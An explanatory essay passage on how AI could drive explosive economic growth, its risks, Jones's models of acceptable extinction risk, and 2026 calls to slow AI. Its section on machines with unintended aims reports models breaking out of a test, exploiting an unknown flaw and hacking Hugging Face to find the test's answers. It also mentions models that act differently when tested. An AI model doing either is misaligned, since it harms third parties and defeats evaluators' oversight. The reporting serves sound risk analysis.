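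Suppose the AI capital is worth 100 units and earns 30% a year, and the machines reinvest everything left after tax. The table shows how much people would receive each year at two tax rates.

| Yearly tax on AI capital | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 40 | 407 |
| 20% | 20 | 52 | 135 |

The lower tax rate gives people less for more than a decade but three times as much after 20 years. At either rate, they would depend almost entirely on the tax, so they would gain from the growth only as long as governments could collect it.

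## What harm could come with it, and how can the risk be weighed against the gains?

Much faster growth could weaken the governments that would have to tax AI capital, and the technology behind it could cause harm that taxes would not repair. Some of the danger comes from the speed of change, and some from machines that plan better than people.

### Less time to respond

Laws, courts and safety standards take years to change. If a law takes five years to pass and put into effect, an economy growing by 3% a year will be 16% larger by then. One growing by 30% will be 3.7 times as large, and may depend on technologies that nobody knew about when the debate began. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Genewein and colleagues think society may have to adapt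 to a series of such changes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Faster growth makes the dilemma worse, because more can go wrong while researchers collect evidence.

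### Weapons and computer attacks

Research that speeds up growth can also make weapons easier to build. A system that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a virus. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Fattahi (2026), summarizing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Neither finding measures how likely an attack is, and someone with a design would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

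The evidence on computer attacks is much stronger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, and many recorded incidents of criminal misuse, whose number is growing rapidly. In 2025 an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

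Falling prices could put such abilities in many more hands. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 or less in eight years. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 1% if 10,000 people have the ability, and nearly 100% if ten million do. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, judges that there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two, but he offers no calculation.

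Defenders can use the same systems. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Software companies can send out a repair within days, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. The bottlenecks that slow economic growth could therefore also slow the defence against a new disease.

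### Power without the need for people

Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and run offices, and those people could refuse. Soldiers can disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can bring down a government. If machines did all this work, whoever controlled them would need far less consent from everyone else. In a January 2026 essay described by Quartz, Amodei warns that power could grow faster than the institutions meant to restrain it.

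The advantage of being first depends on how fast growth becomes. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader is 3% larger when both grow by 3% a year, and 30% larger when they grow by 30%. If output doubled every month, the leader would be about 4,000 times larger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Leads that short would give one company or country overwhelming economic power only if growth became far faster than 30% a year, though a smaller lead in cyberattacks or weapons might be enough to do great damage.

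People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. A government that earns its revenue from machines has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content than one that depends on their work. Falling wages and concentrated ownership would also leave people with less money to defend their interests. Political rights can outlast economic usefulness, as pensioners in democracies have plenty of influence although they no longer work, but they live among working people who expect to retire themselves. No society has done without human labour, so the case for this harm rests on arguments about incentives, with little direct evidence either way.

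### Machines with aims that nobody chose

AI systems might pursue aims that their developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI software. The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

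The ability to plan that could make machines so valuable to the economy could also let them pursue a goal in a way that nobody wanted. A more capable system could do more damage with the same fault. If AI also builds its successors, faults might pass from one generation to the next before people notice them. Testing may not catch such faults, because some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as AAP reports.

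The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that current systems can do harmful things their developers did not ask for, but it can't show how soon a catastrophe might become possible.

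### A break in the other direction

A catastrophe could lower world output, its growth rate, or both. If a disaster halved output and growth then continued at 3% a year, the economy would return to its old size after about 23 years. But a smaller economy would also have fewer people and less money for research. If Roodman's estimated scale effect of 0.55 still applied, halving the economy would also cut its growth rate by about a third, from 3% to 2%. His equation has fitted the data badly since 1960, so this is only a rough indication.

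Lasting stagnation could do more economic damage than a single disaster. If two economies start at the same size, and one loses half its output but then grows by 3% a year while the other avoids disaster but grows by only 0.5% a year, the first overtakes the second after about 28 years. After a century, it is almost six times as large. Stagnation could follow from a shrinking population, a government that suppresses new ideas to protect its own power, or a ban on technology that outlasts the danger it was meant to prevent. So both reckless growth and excessive caution could cause a lasting fall in the growth rate.

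### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

Human extinction would end all growth and everything else people value. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for higher living standards.

In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, but each year brings a chance m that it kills everyone. Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors keep the same consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximise:

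e^(−mT) × u(e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of survival. The second is the value of a year of life, u, at the new level of consumption, with today's American average set at 1. Everything depends on how quickly u rises as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula in which η, as in the saving rule, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For two values of η, and with consumption written as c, it becomes:

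η = 1: u = 6 + ln c

η = 2: u = 7 − 1/c

Both give a value of 6 today. In the first case, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, without limit. In the second, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

Jones gets the starting value from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% chance of extinction, another year of using it gains 10% of a year's consumption against an expected loss of 6%, so society should continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop once the ratio reaches ten. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the outset, so society should never start.

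The next table gives Jones's results for growth of 10% and extends his calculation to 30%, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction in both cases.

| η | Rise in consumption at 10% growth | Total risk accepted | Rise in consumption at 30% growth | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | 26 billion-fold | 55% |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% | 4.4-fold | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% | 2.2-fold | 2.5% |

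When η is 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When η is 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up only 57%. Explosive growth makes people richer before they stop but barely changes the risk worth taking, because extra income beyond a certain point adds little to their lives.

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration. His results therefore show which facts and values matter most in deciding whether to build such an AI, but they can't settle the decision.

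People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept. If η is 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a total risk of about 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept none. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor person who expected to lose a job to machines and own none of them would have much less reason to accept the risk.

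### Longer lives change the answer

In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life is 100 years. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10%, and if it makes consumption infinite immediately. He then repeats both calculations for an AI that also halves the death rate, raising the average life to 200 years.

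| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When η is 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would eventually provide part of that gain without the AI, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

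In Jones's model, longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. With η equal to 2 and no change in growth, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26%. Raising growth to 10% as well would add only about three percentage points. But Jones assumes that AI would double life expectancy. Faster growth in output would not guarantee that, especially if drug trials or slow biology limited medical progress.

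### Do future generations count?

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. Jones includes future people in his second model, but gives their welfare less weight the further away they are. When η is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of the infinite-wealth gamble from 7.1% to 3.1%. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the weight on future welfare approaches that on present welfare, because society would be risking an endless series of generations for a limited gain.

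Longer lives reverse this result. With the same extra weight on the future, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 91% to halve the death rate. That figure depends on his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the model adds up the welfare of everyone who lives. In his simpler example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total years of life. Someone who cares only about that total would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

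In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certainty that 10% of people die, because each person faces the same 10% risk of death. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they accept.

### Is the choice all or nothing?

Jones's main calculations leave out a developer's ability to make AI safer before using it. He writes that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that his calculations then apply to whatever risk remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei likewise argues that the danger depends on how companies train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

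Delaying transformative AI would also do harm. If AI would halve an annual death rate of 1%, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the world's population, or about 42 million people. If we count only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. That threshold rises if we also count lost income and falls if we count future generations. Delay would do much less harm if the medical benefits would take decades to arrive or could come from safer systems.

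Faster growth could make the world safer. Jones describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to endanger itself but still too poor to spend enough on protection. Suppose the world faces a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction until it is ten times richer. At 3% growth, this period would last 78 years and carry a total risk of 14%. At 10% growth, it would last 24 years and carry a total risk of 5%. The advantage would disappear if faster growth raised the yearly chance above about 0.6%, which might easily happen if the growth came from dangerous technology.

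The value of waiting also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society may do best to delay a transformative technology when some of its harm is irreversible. Extinction is the clearest example of such harm. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting a programming error, finds that pausing is best in some cases.

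All these calculations treat society as a single decision-maker, which *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* calls "a big if!" In practice, several companies and countries are making the choice separately. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses sales and barely reduces the total danger.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the end of July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

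The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the same week that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

Amodei went further in his September essay and called for slower progress in AI's abilities, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By the rough calculation above, a two-year delay would be worth the lives lost to it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Amodei did not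 say how large a reduction he expects.

His plan had three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

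In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, with an exception for safety research, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

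A waiting period slows the loop in which AI improves AI, because it lengthens each generation. If every generation doubled the efficiency of AI research and took four months, efficiency would rise eightfold in a year. Adding three months to each generation would reduce the gain to about 3.3-fold, while adding two weeks would reduce it to about 6.3-fold. Neither wait would stop companies from running more copies of their existing models, so growth could still speed up through the wider economy.

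### The case against slowing down

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robot labour. They still favour preparing to slow down, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the July letter, thinks deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis, The Decoder reports.

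Competition is a more immediate obstacle to a slowdown. Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing down but worried that rivals would not cooperate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). Elon Musk, who runs another AI company, endorsed Amodei's call but expects research to continue at the same speed, with companies holding back new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding them back would reduce misuse by customers but do little about models that escape from a company's own tests.

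Governments have the same problem. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. Amodei does want to keep China behind. He supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such restrictions could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to distrust any agreement.

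Other critics object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but does not think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulators. He argues that Amodei's law would give officials a kill switch without ensuring that they used it well, and that costly rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

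Some people think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that people could not control. In Jones's first model, if AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, never using it is the right choice, but if the chance is 1%, that choice is wrong. Nobody can currently measure the danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

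Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts that safe AI is possible without defending the claim. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. He also reports that the independent evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.
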